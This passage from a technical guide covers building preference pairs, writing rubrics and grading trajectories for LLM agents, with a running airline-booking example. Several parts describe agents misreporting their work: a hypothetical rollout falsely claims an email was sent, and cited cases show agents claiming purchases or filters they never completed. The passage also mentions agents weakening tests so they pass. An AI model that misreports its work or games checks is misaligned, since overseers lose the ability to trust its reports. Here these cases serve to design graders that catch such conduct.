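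A fairer comparison in the same paper uses KTO, a method that learns from single examples labelled good or bad. Replacing whole-trajectory labels with step labels from the tree raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on 300 real-website tasks, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on 50 shopping tasks, though the shopping gain amounts to only two or three tasks. These results support using step labels, but not pairs specifically. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also found label conflicts in 39% of the raw website data and 27% of the shopping data, where whole-trajectory labels marked the same action in the same state as correct in one attempt and wrong in another.

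Two states can look the same on the screen but have different histories. Just before the booking change, the booking page looks the same in A and B, but the agent has read the rules only in A. The guardrail could pass the change in A and fail it in B, and Verma's grouping would then put the same action on both sides of a pair. The policy learns nothing from that pair if the wording is identical, because the two training updates cancel, and otherwise it learns to prefer one wording to another.

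Reinforcement-learning methods that compare steps across rollouts have the same problem. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that the most accurate comparison would use only steps that share the current state and the history. As a compromise, it forms groups at several depths of shared history and combines their results. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the last $k$ observations to match exactly. A step with no match contributes no comparison, and longer histories will have fewer matches.

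*Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) uses a looser test, which merges two states if the policy would act similarly in both. The test samples actions in one state and compares their probabilities in both. This could take up to 5,600 model runs for eight attempts of 20 turns each, with ten sampled actions per comparison. The test would also wrongly merge states on the booking page if the policy never checks the rules, because the policy would then act the same way whether or not it had read them.

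### Forcing a fork

A developer can return the agent to a chosen point and have it try more than one action, instead of searching the log for matching states. Putta and colleagues did this with a search tree as their agent explored a website. *TSBPO* (2026) replays a recorded attempt up to the chosen point, so the alternative actions share the real history as well as the same screen.

*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used forks to teach agents when to use a skill, a packaged procedure such as the steps for heating an object. An unnecessary skill can do harm. In one case, an agent was about to buy shares at the customer's limit price of $150. A skill for placing stock orders brought the live price of $227.16 into the conversation. The agent used that price instead, and the order failed.

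Their method, SelSkill, builds pairs as follows:

1. Run the current policy and find the points where it was least certain what to write next. The measure is entropy, $H(h)=-\sum_v p(v\mid h)\ln p(v\mid h)$, where $p(v\mid h)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$ after history $h$. SelSkill takes the three most uncertain points after skill calls and the three most uncertain elsewhere.
2. At each point, use a temporary instruction to make the agent call the skill in one branch and skip it in another.
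3. Let the branches run to the end of the task.
4. Prefer a success to a failure. If both branches succeed, prefer the one that took fewer steps after the fork. If both fail, discard them.
5. Restore the original prompt and train with DPO on only the agent's first three turns after the fork.

The last step is to mask the dozens of actions that follow the decision, so that the update doesn't apply the preference label to them. The final outcome still determines which branch is better.

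Chen, Lin and colleagues tested different mixtures of pairs on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, using a Qwen3-8B agent they had already trained with GRPO.

| Preference data | Success rate | Skill calls per attempt | Skill calls that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 2.55 | 70.9% |
| Whole-trajectory pairs | 75.0% | 1.30 | 75.4% |
| Forks at uncertain points | 70.3% | 1.77 | 81.0% |
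| Forks at skill calls | 80.5% | 4.29 | 41.7% |
| Whole-trajectory pairs and forks at uncertain points | 82.8% | 0.66 | 94.1% |

The mixture beat whole-trajectory pairs by 7.8 points, but forks at uncertain points alone did worse than whole-trajectory pairs. The percentages fit a test of 128 attempts, in which 7.8 points is ten attempts, so chance could account for much of the difference. When the update covered every turn after the fork instead of three, success was 82.0%, which would be one attempt fewer, so the mask made little measurable difference here. Two more rounds of collecting pairs and training raised success to 86.7%.

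Ranking the shorter of two successes higher has a risk that these household tasks don't reveal. Suppose a developer forks the airline agent at its first step, making it read the fare rules in one branch and skip them in the other. If the fare rules happen to allow the change, both branches succeed, and the ranking favors the one that skipped them because it is shorter. That is reasonable when the extra steps are wasted, but it will also train the agent to skip precautions that happened not to matter on that task.

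Chance can also produce meaningless labels. If a decision makes no difference and each branch succeeds half the time, half of all forks will still end with one success and one failure. Running more continuations from each branch would give a better estimate but take more compute. Collecting the ALFWorld data, including the whole trajectories, already took 11.7 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 2.7 hours for the preference training. Many forks also produce no pair because both branches have the same result. When Chen, Lin and colleagues forked at every skill call, they kept only 0.18 pairs per game, compared with 0.57 under their uncertainty rule. Forking at every call led to the same final success rate, 82.8%, but required about three times as much sampling.

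Like Putta and colleagues' search, forking requires an environment that the developer can reset, which rules out steps such as emailing a real customer.

### Contrasting the model's action with an expert's

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid running the environment during training. They start from expert trajectories and treat each expert action as the chosen one. The rejected action comes from the model under training:

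1. Train the model on the expert trajectories by SFT and freeze a copy as the reference model.
2. At each expert state, sample four possible next actions from the current model without carrying them out.
3. Remove actions with an invalid format and those that match the expert's, meaning the same tool with the same arguments. Skip the state if nothing remains.
4. Take the model's most probable remaining action as the rejected one.
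5. Train on the pairs with DPO plus the SFT loss at half weight, then sample new rejected actions from the updated model. The main experiments repeat this for five rounds.

Both actions follow the same expert history, so only the decision remains in the loss. Chen and Yuille divide $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's token count, which stops long actions from dominating. They also show each decision in several formats, for example with the tools renamed, so the policy can't succeed by learning to prefer one format.

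They compared this with ETO, a method from Song and colleagues that trains on pairs of whole trajectories. Each cell shows the ETO score followed by the Agentic-DPO score, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Qwen3.5 model | StableToolBench (tool calls) | τ-bench retail (customer service) | Mind2Web (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 85.3 → 90.9 | 28.5 → 35.2 | 48.5 → 52.3 |
| 4B | 88.5 → 91.3 | 32.6 → 38.5 | 50.5 → 54.5 |
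| 9B | 92.5 → 94.1 | 20.9 → 41.4 | 56.8 → 64.4 |

On τ-bench, the gains of about 6 to 7 points for the smaller models are probably a better guide than the 20.5-point gain for the largest model, because ETO was very unstable with the largest model, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. GRPO scored 40.0% with the 9B model, about the same as Agentic-DPO, but each GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

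Some of the advantage comes from the reformatting. Without it, the 2B model still scored 88.0% on StableToolBench, ahead of ETO. But on altered versions of the same tasks, with changes such as renamed tools or extra text, it scored 76.6%, while ETO scored 81.3%.

The rejected action may also be acceptable. Suppose the airline expert reads the fare rules and then looks up the booking, while the model would look up the booking first. Either order works, but the filter only removes actions that match the expert's, so the lookup can become the rejected action. Choosing the model's most probable alternative makes this more likely as the model improves, since more of its first choices will be sensible. The problem would not show up on Mind2Web, which scores each step against a recorded action. τ-bench is the better test here because it checks the result of the task, although the training trajectories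 came from the same benchmark.

Agentic-DPO does not measure what the rejected action would have led to. A guardrail that evaluates each step as it happens has a similar limitation. An unusual search might look wasteful but turn up a fact the agent needs. Continuing both branches would reveal this, but it would require running the environment, which Agentic-DPO avoids.

The expert data also covers only the states the expert reached, so if the expert never met a tool error, there are no examples of recovering from one. Chen and Yuille partly address this by inserting a mistaken call and its error message into some histories before asking for the expert's next action. They still expect online reinforcement learning to help with tasks that require exploring far beyond the expert data.

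### Aligning attempts of different lengths

A developer may want to compare two complete trajectories step by step when one contains extra steps. Plain DPO can handle unequal lengths because it computes a total for each trajectory separately, but a step-by-step comparison requires knowing which steps correspond.

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs for phone agents. Annotators carried out each of 151 tasks twice, once as a user who prioritizes privacy and once as a user who prioritizes convenience. The private version might add steps such as refusing a permission or logging out. A language model helped find where the two trajectories diverged, and people checked the result. The researchers filled the missing positions in the shorter trajectory with a placeholder called "no_action".

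Matching the steps of airline rollouts A and B by number would compare reading the rules with moving the booking, and moving the booking with sending the email. Adding a "no_action" placeholder at the start of B aligns the last two steps, so the only remaining difference is "read the rules" in A and "no_action" in B.

The method, called TIPO, then computes a DPO score $z_t$ for each position $t$ and multiplies it by two factors:

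$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\ln\sigma(m_t\,\alpha_t\,z_t)$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ ranges from 0 to 1. It is larger when, according to a set of scoring rules, the chosen action expresses the user's privacy preference more strongly than the rejected one. The gate $m_t$ is 0 if the chosen action is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. When $m_t$ is 0, the loss at that position is constant, so the position has no effect on the policy.

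The gate stops the policy from learning to write "no_action", but it also removes the signal for leaving out a step. If A is chosen over B, the policy can learn to add the step of reading the rules. If a developer prefers B because that step is unnecessary, the gate removes the position and the policy learns nothing from it. Alignment also can't give the two trajectories a shared history after they diverge. The agent may be on different screens, so later positions can compare actions that were never available at the same time.

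With a Qwen2.5VL-3B agent, TIPO scored 46.2 out of 100 for following the user's privacy preference, compared with 31.9 for DPO. Using only the gate gave 35.5, and using only the weights gave 38.9. Agreement with the steps in human demonstrations was nearly the same, at 65.6% for TIPO and 65.3% for DPO. TIPO scored 66.7% and DPO 59.3% on whether the agent behaved clearly differently for the two kinds of user, but these figures are consistent with a test of 27 tasks, where TIPO would lead by only two. The larger gain in following preferences may also be overstated, because both training and testing relied on rules about which actions protect privacy.

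### Choosing what to compare

*Skill or Skip?* got its best results by combining whole trajectories with single decisions, and reinforcement learning provides related evidence. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when every continuation either wins or loses, applying GRPO to branches of the same tree gives the same form of update as step-level DPO, apart from a weight. *PTGPO* (2026) combines credit from shared histories with credit for the whole attempt. Removing the shared-history part lowered its results by 19.8 points on ALFWorld, 17.5 on WebShop and 11.3 on the puzzle game Sokoban. Removing the whole-attempt part had little effect on ALFWorld but caused larger drops on WebShop and Sokoban.

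A developer who can afford only one kind of pair could choose as follows:

- **Whole trajectories** when quality depends on how many actions fit together, or when there is no reliable way to judge a step or return to an earlier state.
- **Forked continuations** when the same choice keeps recurring, such as whether to call a tool, and the simulator can restore the moment before it.
- **Logged actions with guardrail verdicts** when a program can check a rule at the moment of action. The match should include any earlier steps on which the rule depends.
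- **Expert actions against the model's own** when demonstrations are plentiful, running the environment is expensive, and most departures from the expert really are mistakes.

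## Writing a rubric for an agent's task

A preference pair records which of two attempts is better but not why, whereas a rubric states the reasons before anyone grades an attempt. Its author has to decide what counts as one criterion, whether each criterion concerns the result or the agent's conduct, what evidence would show whether it was met, how much weight it gets, and what the agent must never do.

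### A rubric for the airline task

One possible rubric for moving the booking and emailing the confirmation is:

| Criterion | Weight | Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is on the new date in the system | 3 | Result | Booking database |
| The agent read the fare rules before any change | 2 | Conduct | Tool calls, in order |
| A confirmation email went out | 2 | Result | Log of outgoing mail |
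| The agent's final message is true | 1 | Conduct | The message, compared with the database and the mail log |

A grader marks each criterion $i$ as met ($s_i=1$) or unmet ($s_i=0$). The score is the weighted share of criteria met, where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights add up to 8, so a correct grading of the four rollouts gives these scores:

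| Rollout | Booking | Fare rules | Email | True message | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8/8 = 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Unlike the outcome check, the rubric gives each of the four a different score. It ranks C, which lied about the email, above D, which admitted its failure. To reverse that order, the author would have to give the true message a weight of more than 3, so that honesty counts for more than moving the booking.

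This rubric only suits a customer whose fare allows the change. If the fare rules forbid it, the agent should leave the booking unchanged, and the first criterion would reward it for breaking the rules. Rubric writers therefore often write a separate rubric for each task. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions and found that rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response was concise.

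### How much one criterion should cover

The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how rubrics fail, gives the example of a single 10-point item requiring a summary to be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. Two graders who both find a summary accurate but dull could give it very different marks. If the grader can only mark an item as met or unmet, combining requirements loses information. For example, an airline rubric with all four requirements in one criterion would pass A and give B, C and D all 0.

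Criteria can also be too small. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, which covers rubrics for both written answers and agents' tasks, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting criteria as finely as possible makes scores worse. They aim for the smallest criteria that are still meaningful, a standard they call "maximum viable atomicity". They warn that without this, training can favor responses that are confidently wrong but look similar to correct ones.

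This can happen in the airline task. Suppose the author splits the booking criterion into four parts worth 0.75 points each: the agent calls the change tool, it gives the right booking number, it gives the right date, and the database shows the new date. If D's calls were correct and failed only because of the tool error, D earns 2.25 of the 3 points. Its score rises from 0.375 to 0.656, above C's 0.625, even though C moved the booking and D didn't. A correct call doesn't help the customer unless the booking moves, so the four parts belong in one criterion.

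Mehta and colleagues still want many criteria, because this lets training distinguish a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria from one that meets 15. Their rubrics have 10 to 40, with a median of 19. The number of criteria matters less than whether each one describes something worth having.

### Result or conduct

Result criteria describe the state of the world after the attempt, and conduct criteria describe how the agent worked. Without the conduct criterion about fare rules, B would get full marks on the airline rubric. But a conduct criterion can also penalize a good way of doing the task. One way to decide whether to include one is to ask if a competent person would object to a good result reached without that step. An airline manager would object to changing bookings without reading the rules, because the next customer's fare might forbid the change. The manager probably wouldn't care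 whether the agent looked up the booking or the rules first.

Past failures are a good source of conduct criteria. Mehta and colleagues describe CoreCraft, a simulated company in which agents carry out office work. An analysis of twelve models on 150 of its tasks found five levels of failure: calling tools incorrectly, planning badly, not adapting when a plan fails, losing track of facts in the record, and lacking common sense. In one case, a search for "Vortex Labs" found nothing because the system stored the name as "VortexLabs", and less adaptable models accepted the empty result. A useful criterion would be "Tries another spelling before reporting that the brand doesn't exist". "Makes at least three searches" would be a poor substitute, because the agent could meet it by repeating the same search.

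Some rubrics for agents grade conduct only indirectly, through the finished work. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for agents that repair software, but their grader sees only the final patch (the changes to the code). They withheld the agent's reasoning and tool calls because earlier work had found that reasoning could unduly influence a grader. One group of criteria covers cheating, such as weakening a test to make it pass. The grader can catch misconduct only if it shows up in the patch, as a weakened test might.

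### What evidence would settle it

An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence, as rollout C shows. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, collects three records of each attempt outside the agent's view: a trace of the agent's actions, the logs kept by the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. Its 2,159 criteria, about seven per task, draw on these records. Programs check objective conditions such as the contents of a file, and a language model judges open-ended qualities such as the writing.

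Ye and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do all the grading by itself. Given the full transcript and the grading code, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined system had detected. When it was also given the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small, but the model had the evidence and still missed the violations, so the difference came from running the checks. Rubric authors should therefore word criteria so that a program checks them wherever possible.

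In the airline rubric, a program can check the booking, the order of the tool calls and the mail log. A reader is needed only to judge whether the final message is true. A criterion like "considers the fare rules carefully" would go beyond the evidence, because the tool log shows only that the agent opened them.

For criteria that do need a reader, Mehta and colleagues recommend including the correct answer. "The booking is on 12 May" is easier to grade than "the booking is on the right date", because the grader doesn't have to work out the date. They also test every criterion before use:

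1. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that a language model gives the same verdict.
2. If the verdicts differ, the author looks for ambiguity in the wording and revises it.
3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too.

This procedure exposed a problem with a criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration. The model flagged "his heart", so the author specified that alliteration meant repeating stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. The next section covers grading mistakes that can occur even with a well-tested criterion.

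### How much it weighs and what is forbidden

Each criterion in a rubric usually gets one of a few levels of importance. Raghavendra and colleagues use weights of 1 for nice-to-have, 2 for important and 3 for must-have. Gunjal and colleagues use labels, and one version of their method converts these to weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls (common or serious errors to avoid).

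In a weighted sum, success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. Aich and colleagues measure the worst case, which is the largest share of the score that an attempt can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. An airline attempt keeps 0.625 if it fails only the booking criterion and 0.875 if it fails only the truth criterion, so the worst case is 0.875 if both are core. Across 60 expert-written rubrics, the worst case averaged 0.95. A high worst case is hard to avoid in long rubrics, since with 20 equally weighted criteria, failing one lowers the score by only 5%.

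For some actions, such as changing another customer's booking, losing a few points isn't enough. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, for example "the response avoids misinformation", and award points for meeting them. This is risky with agents, because one that does nothing avoids nearly every error. Mehta and colleagues have a separate class of criteria that can only subtract points. Ye and colleagues go further and multiply the whole score by a safety term:

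$$\text{score}=s_{\text{safety}}\,(\alpha\,s_{\text{completion}}+\beta\,s_{\text{robustness}})$$

Here $s_{\text{completion}}$ is the score for the task itself, and $s_{\text{robustness}}$ is the share of tool types the agent later got to work, out of those that failed because of deliberately injected errors. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 rules forbidding certain actions across 86 of the tasks. Breaking any of them sets $s_{\text{safety}}$ to 0, which makes the whole score 0.

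If the airline forbade changing a booking before reading the fare rules, a gate like this would lower B's score from 0.75 to 0. B would then rank below D, which achieved nothing for the customer. That may be what the airline wants, but a false alarm would also reduce a good attempt's score to 0, so gates are safest for rules that a program can check exactly.

### Deriving criteria from reference answers

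Writing a rubric by hand for each of several thousand training tasks takes a lot of work. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers. They wanted criteria that reflected expert knowledge, covered several aspects of quality including common errors, differed in importance, and made sense to a grader without outside information.

They tested how much the reference answers mattered by training models on about 3,500 medical prompts that already had physicians' rubrics. On a separate set of 1,000 prompts, models trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for model-written rubrics without references and 34.8% for the physicians' rubrics. Access to a good answer mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the criteria, at least for single answers in medicine.

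An agent's final answer may not contain enough information for this method. If the answer is "Your flight is now on 12 May, and I have emailed a confirmation", a model could write criteria for the booking and the email, but it would have little reason to require that the agent check the fare rules. A reference trajectory would include that check, but it would also include incidental choices, such as which page the expert opened first, and the model could turn those into requirements.

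### Asking experts

Mehta and colleagues had experts write the rubrics for ComplexConstraints, a set of prompts for testing and training models. One expert wrote each prompt and a reference response, which guided the rubric. A second expert reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Before writing criteria, the experts read several model responses and restated what the user wanted in their own words.

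This step matters when the literal request is misleading. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing a Spanish article about economics. A rubric based only on the literal request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, and training on it would teach the model to ignore the context.

Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 of these prompts raised the average share of criteria it met by 15.5 percentage points on held-out prompts. In a separate experiment, training an agent with rubrics in CoreCraft raised its scores by 7.4 points on τ²-bench and 4.5 points on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL. These results are more informative than the gains on held-out rubrics because both benchmarks lay outside the training environment. They show that expert rubrics can improve an agent, but they do not show that cheaper rubrics would have done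 worse.

Rubrics are also a commercial product. Scale AI, Surge AI and Snorkel AI all sell data or related services for training and evaluating AI models. The papers by Gunjal and colleagues and by Raghavendra and colleagues came from Scale AI, Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, and most of the researchers on the paper by Aich and colleagues work at Snorkel AI. Much of the evidence that good rubrics are valuable therefore comes from companies that could profit from demand for them. The results may still be right, but independent comparisons of expert-written and model-written rubrics are especially useful for this reason.

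### Exploring the environment first

A problem description often leaves out things an expert would check. For example, a bug report may not mention other parts of the program that use the faulty function. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore had an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explore the code for up to 30 turns before writing a rubric. Its criteria fell into four groups: whether the patch changes only what it needs to, whether it meets the stated requirements, whether it avoids cheating and careless changes, and whether the code should run as intended. GPT-5 then graded each patch without running it.

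*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested its rubrics on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. A model produced 16 patches for each problem, which counted as solved if the patch with the highest rubric score passed hidden tests. According to the paper's shorter account, when the same model wrote rubrics from the problem description alone, the share of problems solved fell by 4.0 percentage points for patches from one model and 1.4 for patches from the other. The table subtracts these losses from the main results.

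| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B, problems solved | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By a language model without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a rubric written without exploration | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| By a rubric written after exploration | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubric written without exploration did no better than no rubric. For Qwen3-Coder's patches, exploration added only 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500, so its benefit there is less certain.

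Raghavendra and colleagues also compared the rubric scores of Qwen3-32B's patches with the test results. The area under the ROC curve was 0.886, so a randomly chosen passing patch would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Some disagreements could be cases where the rubric revealed a problem the tests missed. In a sample of 100 problems, when a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for reasons such as requiring one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so its judgments were not an independent check.

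The human developers' patches averaged more than 0.8 but often lost points for where they changed the code. An agent that explores a program may find one good place for a repair and then write a criterion that rejects repairs in other good places.

### Contrasting good and bad attempts

A language model can also write rubrics from preference pairs. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, gives the model a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and has it write criteria that explain the preference. The model writes hard rules for explicit requirements and principles for implicit qualities. One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer says that the writer was not delighted, while the rejected answer says that the writer did not hear from the person. The rubric requires the negative form and includes principles that the answer should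 preserve the sentence's intent and structure.

The same model then uses the rubric to choose between the two answers. Liu and colleagues drop the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer. When there are more than two answers, the model has to choose correctly in at least half of the pairs, and they keep the rubric only for the pairs where it does.

This filter removes some bad rubrics, but passing it is weak evidence that the criteria are good. With a single pair, a random choice would pass half the time, and the model may recognize the better answer without any help from the rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, address this by comparing the judge's confidence with and without the rubric. Let $m_0$ be the log-probability that the judge gives to choosing the preferred answer minus the log-probability of choosing the rejected one, without a rubric. Let $m(r)$ be the same difference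 with rubric $r$. The rubric counts as helpful or misleading under these conditions:

$$\text{helpful: } m(r)>\max(0,m_0),\qquad \text{misleading: } m(r)<\min(0,m_0)$$

Suppose $m_0=0.4$ and $m(r)=0.2$. The judge still makes the right choice, so the rubric would pass the filter in *OpenRubrics*. But the rubric has made the judge less confident, so it doesn't count as helpful in C2.

Kawabata and Sugawara sample 16 rubrics for each pair of answers, and more if needed. They use DPO to train a model to write better rubrics, with the most helpful rubric as chosen and the most misleading one as rejected. They also train the judge to recognize and ignore misleading rubrics.

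Both methods depend on what differs between the two attempts. For the airline task, contrasting A with C would reveal the missing email and the false claim, but not the importance of reading the fare rules, because both agents read them. Contrasting B with D could even produce a bad criterion. Only the agent in D, the failed attempt, read the rules, so a model might propose "acts without unnecessary lookups." That criterion could pass the filter in *OpenRubrics* and count as helpful in C2, because it favors the attempt with the better label. Neither paper tested its method on agents' trajectories, where differences like this are common.

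### What can go wrong

The airline rubric has its own weaknesses, which show up when it is used to score deliberately bad attempts. An agent that opens nothing, changes nothing and tells the customer so has arguably met the criterion about reading the rules "before any change", because it made no change. It would score 0.375, the same as D. Requiring the agent to have read the rules, and to have done so before any change, would reduce this to 0.125.

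Suppose an agent reads the rules, fails to move the booking, sends a confirmation email anyway and claims success. It would score 0.5, more than D, which failed honestly. The author can fix this by requiring the date in the email to match the database. Neither correction changes the scores of the original four rollouts.

The next table shows other common defects.

| Defect | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
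| Missing | No criterion about the fare rules | A and B both score 1.0 |
| Irrelevant | An extra criterion, with weight 2, for offering a seat upgrade | A falls to 0.8 for omitting something nobody wanted |
| Contradictory | "Asks no further questions" and "Asks the customer to confirm the date" | No attempt can get full marks |
| Ambiguous | "Handles the fare rules appropriately" | B scores 0.75 or 1.0, depending on the grader |
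| Over-constrained | "Reads the fare rules as its first action" | A good attempt that looks up the booking first falls to 0.75 |
| Double-counted | "A confirmation email went out" and "The agent notified the customer by email", with weight 2 each | C falls from 0.625 to 0.5 for a single omission |
| Uncheckable | "The customer read the email" | The records can't settle it, so the grader has to guess |

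A missing criterion tends to cause false credit (marking a bad attempt as good), while an over-constrained criterion tends to cause false rejection (marking a good attempt as bad). Aich and colleagues also warn about bundled criteria, weights that don't match importance, and criteria an agent can meet superficially, such as by mentioning a keyword.

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara had two models compare pairs of written answers in 300 examples that each had a good and a bad rubric. Without a rubric, one model was right 50.3% of the time and the other 61.0%. Good rubrics raised these figures to 58.5% and 74.7%, and bad ones lowered them to 39.6% and 49.3%. The effect may be somewhat overstated, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one.

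Training the rubric writer, Qwen3-8B, removed many defects from its rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara examined 80 rubrics it wrote before training and 80 it wrote afterwards, without knowing which were which. A rubric could have more than one defect.

| Defect | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key requirements | 17 | 8 |
| Irrelevant criteria | 21 | 10 |
| Contradictory criteria | 3 | 3 |
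| Ambiguous criteria | 27 | 4 |
| Over-constrained criteria | 10 | 15 |
| None of these | 28 | 42 |

Ambiguity fell most, but nearly half of the rubrics still had a defect. The rise in over-constrained rubrics is small enough to be chance, but the training could also explain it. The training favors rubrics that separate two particular answers, and an extra requirement can do that even if the user never asked for it. These rubrics were for single answers, so the counts may not apply to agents, whose rubrics also have to account for tool errors and alternative routes.

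### Planting defects on purpose

Aich and colleagues studied defects in agents' rubrics by deliberately adding them to 60 rubrics written by people, half for professional tasks from GDPval and half for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They made 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight kinds of defect affecting about a quarter, half or three quarters of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote, merged and duplicated criteria, but deleting them didn't require a model.

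GPT-5.5 then helped measure each rubric in 17 ways, such as how relevant its criteria were and how much they overlapped. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measurements to identify the defect. On the 480 rubrics with about half their criteria affected, the classifier was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read each rubric and named the defect directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

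The classifier had an advantage in this comparison. It was trained on labeled examples and received data on how each rubric's measurements had changed from the undamaged original. A developer with a new rubric would have no such original to compare against. Claude Opus 4.8 received only the rubric and the task, and it also had to recognize the 60 undamaged rubrics. It recognized them only 18% of the time, and it never identified criteria that lacked the information needed to check them. A developer who asks a model whether a rubric has problems may therefore get many false alarms.

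Merging two criteria into one made the rubric worse but raised its average relevance, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A model trained to write rubrics with high average relevance could therefore learn to merge criteria. Aich and colleagues didn't train any agents on the damaged rubrics, so their experiment shows how to detect defects but not which ones do the most harm in training.

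Poor weights are hard to find by checking the criteria themselves. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from core criteria to minor ones without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 measurements didn't detect the change. So they compared each criterion's weight with how many members of a five-person panel called it essential. For 10 of the 48 rubrics where this was possible, the correlation was negative, so heavier criteria tended to get fewer votes.

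The evidence is weaker than Aich and colleagues suggest when they describe these rubrics as weighted backwards. A language model played the panel's five expert roles, and five votes give only a rough ranking. A correlation just below zero also counts as negative. A developer who finds a negative correlation should reread the weights with someone who knows the work before changing them.

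## Grading a trajectory and measuring how often the grade is right

A rubric with clear criteria and sensible weights can still produce wrong scores, because the grader can misjudge whether an attempt met a criterion. The grader's accuracy depends on its ability and on the evidence available to it. Developers can measure that accuracy only by comparing the grader's verdicts with careful human labels.

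### What a grader can see

The cheapest grader to run reads only the agent's final message. In the airline example, rollout C ends by falsely claiming that the confirmation email was sent. A grader that sees only this message will probably give C credit both for sending the email and for reporting truthfully, which would raise its score from 0.625 to 1.0, the same as A's. A stronger model wouldn't help, because nothing in the message shows that the claim is false.

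A developer can also give the grader the full trajectory, text extracted from the files the agent changed, or access to the environment, where it can open files and query services.

| Criterion | Full trajectory | Extracted files | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking on the new date | The tool's reply to the change request | Nothing, unless the extraction covers the booking database | The current record |
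| Fare rules read first | The order of the tool calls | Nothing | Nothing, unless the service logs every lookup |
| Email sent | Whether the agent called the mail tool, and the reply | Nothing, unless the extraction covers the mail log | The log of outgoing mail |

A grader that inspects only the final state, like the outcome check, can't tell A from B. But the trajectory still looks fine if the mail service accepts a message and later fails to deliver it, so an airline would want its grader to have both the final state and the trajectory.

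The trajectory also contains the agent's own account of its work, and graders tend to accept it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a test of graders on web agents, describes an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and passed the attempt. Another agent was told to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the grader wrote that the agent had bought it.

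In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as graders with and without access to the environment. They collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, then let the grader inspect it with tools. Access raised GPT-5-mini's F1 (a score that falls when a grader passes failed trajectories or fails successful ones) from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for PowerPoint tasks, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for Postgres databases, at 2 and 6.

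More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Even the best grader with tools made many mistakes.

### Four graders and 2,464 criteria

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares complete grading systems. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, covers 24 tasks typical of junior investment bankers' work, such as building a valuation model in Excel. They come from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. Each of the 24 tasks has one attempt, by an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5, and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria.

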